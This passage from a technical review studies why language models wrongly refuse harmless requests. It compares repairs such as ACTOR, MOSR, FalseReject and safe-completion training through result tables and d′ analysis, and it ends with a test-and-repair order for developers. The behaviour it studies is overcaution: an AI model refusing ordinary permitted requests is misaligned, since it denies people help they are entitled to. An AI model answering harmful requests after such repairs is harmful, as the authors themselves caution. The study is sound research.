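| ACTOR, Llama 2 7B | 38.5 → 9.3 | 99.6 → 99.0 | 46.8 → 47.1 |
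| ACTOR, Llama 2 13B | 39.5 → 15.9 | 100 → 99.6 | 53.6 → 53.5 |
| ACTOR, Gemma 7B | 28.2 → 23.0 | 94.0 → 92.5 | 50.9 → 51.3 |
| MOSR, Llama 3 8B | 40.3 → 25.4 | 86.3 → 91.4 | 63.8 → 63.7 |
| MOSR, Mistral 7B | 13.5 → 21.0 | 53.9 → 87.8 | 59.1 → 58.6 |
| MOSR, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.1 → 14.8 | 81.9 → 82.9 | – |

ACTOR worked in Llama 2 7B only when Dabas and colleagues trained a middle layer. Training layer 5 or 25 left average compliance with harmless prompts at about 61%, compared with 90.7% for layer 13. ProSafePrune also helped this model most when it changed middle layers. This doesn't prove that over-refusal begins in those layers, since other layers might have needed a different training strength.

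Although ACTOR retrains the representation, much of its effect could come from a higher refusal threshold. Training with 25 XSTest prompts as examples of over-refusal raised compliance on OR-Bench-Hard from 29.5% to 73.1%, close to the 76.3% reached with all 100 prompts. A higher threshold would produce such a broad improvement from a few examples. Results on AdvBench can't rule out this explanation because its requests are openly harmful and might exceed even a much higher threshold. Dabas and colleagues did not test harmful requests that resemble the harmless ones. They also found that stronger training quickly made the model less safe.

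If we count every failed attack as a refusal, MOSR raised d′ by a similar amount in Llama (from about 1.3 to 2.0) and Mistral (from about 1.2 to 2.0). The false refusal rate alone would hide Mistral's improvement, because Mistral also became much more inclined to refuse, which outweighed the better separation on harmless prompts. In Qwen, neither d′ nor the false refusal rate changed much.

One drawback of MOSR's weighting is that it gives the least training to the harmful requests that most resemble benign ones. Developers would most want to check that the model correctly refuses these requests, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues did not test them separately. They found that training moved the states for OR-Bench-Hard prompts closer to those for safe prompts, but the late-layer states could have moved closer simply because the model had begun to answer both kinds of prompt.

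### Changing the examples and the desired answer

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides about 15,000 training prompts on 44 subjects that look harmful but are meant to be harmless. One language model wrote the prompts and another judged whether they were safe. The researchers kept only prompts that at least one of several other models refused and that a final model check confirmed were harmless. People then reviewed the separate test set of 1,100 prompts.

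The example answers in FalseReject distinguish safe from unsafe interpretations of the prompt, help with the safe one and warn about the unsafe one. The researchers trained base models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 FalseReject examples. One set of general examples, Tulu 3, was for ordinary chat models, and the other was for models that reason before answering.

The table shows their useful safety rate. Full answers and safe partial answers count as successes for harmless prompts, while refusals and safe partial answers count as successes for harmful ones.

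| Model and training data (%) | OR-Bench-Hard, harmless | SORRY-Bench, harmful | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Tulu 3 | 44.6 | 94.7 | 52.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, Tulu 3 and FalseReject | 64.7 | 95.6 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning | 98.3 | 32.9 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning and FalseReject | 100.0 | 97.8 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Tulu 3 | 53.3 | 91.8 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Tulu 3 and FalseReject | 77.5 | 94.7 | 68.6 |
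| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 97.8 | 44.4 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning and FalseReject | 99.9 | 96.7 | 75.1 |

FalseReject improved the ordinary chat models on harmless prompts without making them less safe on these tests. But Lu and colleagues found that adding harmless prompts to ordinary refusal training did not reduce false refusals on OR-Bench. FalseReject's more detailed answers may explain the difference, and the results of reasoning-augmented training also suggest this. However, the FalseReject and Lu experiments differed in other ways too.

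The reasoning models' nearly perfect scores are less informative. A model could score 100% on both tests by giving every sensitive prompt the same cautious partial answer, even if it could not tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. FalseReject's examples train models to give roughly this kind of answer. The harmful test sets also lack close counterparts of the harmless prompts. Counting full answers, partial answers and refusals separately on matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts would show whether the model had become better at telling the two apart.

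OpenAI's safe-completion training also changes the desired answer. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the model first learns to reason about written safety policies. Reinforcement learning then rewards helpful answers and penalises unsafe ones in proportion to their severity. It can also reward indirect help, such as redirecting the user to something safe. The aim is for the model to judge whether its answer is safe, instead of using the user's apparent intent to decide whether to refuse.

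OpenAI reports that this approach made responses to dual-use prompts (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) safer, made the remaining failures less severe and substantially increased helpfulness. The evidence includes controlled experiments and a comparison of GPT-5 with the earlier model o3. The comparison is weaker evidence about the training method because the models also differ in other ways. Dual-use prompts are a better test than openly harmful ones, but better answers to them still don't show whether o3 had misinterpreted the prompts.

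Safe completions also make refusal rates harder to interpret, because a safe partial answer to a harmful request counts as a failure to refuse. Jordan's refusal rates on OR-Bench-Hard and HarmBench give d′ values of about 1.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol and 2.2 for GPT-5 mini, which suggests that GPT-5 mini better separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. GPT-5.6 sol's lower value could partly reflect safe partial answers.

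*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's refusal boundary and makes its responses more explanatory and constructive. This may make a false refusal more useful to the user, but the model still doesn't answer a request it should have answered.

### Repairs that compensate for another fault

A repair that keeps correct refusals may still leave the original fault in place. In the earlier two-number example, suppose the model misreads the Python question and gives it a harm number of 0.6 instead of 0.2, while the number for violent wording stays at 0.7. With the original weights of (0.6, 0.4), the question scores 0.64, above the threshold of 0.5, so the model refuses it.

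Changing the weights to (0.6, 0.1) lowers the Python question's score to 0.43, while the question about killing a person, with a state of (0.9, 0.9), still scores 0.63. The repair works on both prompts, although the model still gives the Python question too high a harm number. It could still wrongly refuse a less violently worded question that it misreads in the same way and gives a slightly higher harm number.

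The reverse can also happen. Suppose the model interprets the Python question correctly as (0.2, 0.7), but weights of (0.2, 0.8) give it a score of 0.60. If training reduces the wording number to 0.4, the score falls to 0.36. The model now answers the question, but the faulty weights haven't changed and might still cause false refusals of other prompts.

Researchers can use a frozen harmfulness probe, or ask the model directly whether a request could cause harm, to help determine whether a repair changed how the model interprets the request or only whether it refuses. But even a drop in the harmfulness score wouldn't show that misinterpretation caused the original over-refusal.

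Wang, Hu et al. and Dabas et al. took their refusal directions only from the template's tokens, so their results don't show whether refusal training changed how the model interpreted the prompts.

### An order of tests for developers

Developers should first measure whether the model still separates harmless prompts from similar harmful ones. They can collect harmless requests that the model refuses and pair each with a harmful request that covers the same subject and shares as many words as possible. Pan and colleagues offer a method for finding prompts near the model's safety boundary and a multilingual over-refusal test that could reveal problems in other languages.

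As in Tsatsos's study, a probe should beat a text-only classifier on pairs left out of its training. The test also needs enough harmful prompts, because a model that refuses all 100 harmful prompts in a test could still have a true failure rate of about 3%.

The next step is to find where the groups begin to overlap. Developers can compare probes at the request's last token and the template's last token, layer by layer, and apply the base model's frozen probe to the chat model. They can then steer or patch at the suspected location to test whether it affects refusal. The table can help them choose which repair to try first.

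| Result of the tests | First repair to try |
|---|---|
| The groups separate well, but the model's threshold is too low | Subtract a small amount of the refusal direction |
| The groups separate at the end of the request but overlap just before the answer | Remove a false-refusal vector, or train the model's responses on matched pairs |
| The groups overlap in the chat model but not in the base model | Retrain the layers where the overlap begins, using matched pairs |
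| The groups overlap in both models | Add contrasting examples from the affected subjects |
| Reviewers cannot agree whether the requests are harmful | Train the model to give safe, partial help |

After the repair, developers should repeat the original tests on new prompts and check general ability. They should also check separately that the model still refuses openly harmful requests, jailbreaks and the harmful half of the matched pairs. If false refusals fall but d′ on the matched pairs stays the same, the repair has only moved the threshold. Developers then have to decide, subject by subject, whether the drop in false refusals justifies the extra harmful answers, because a harmful answer about weapons can do far more damage than one about mild insults.
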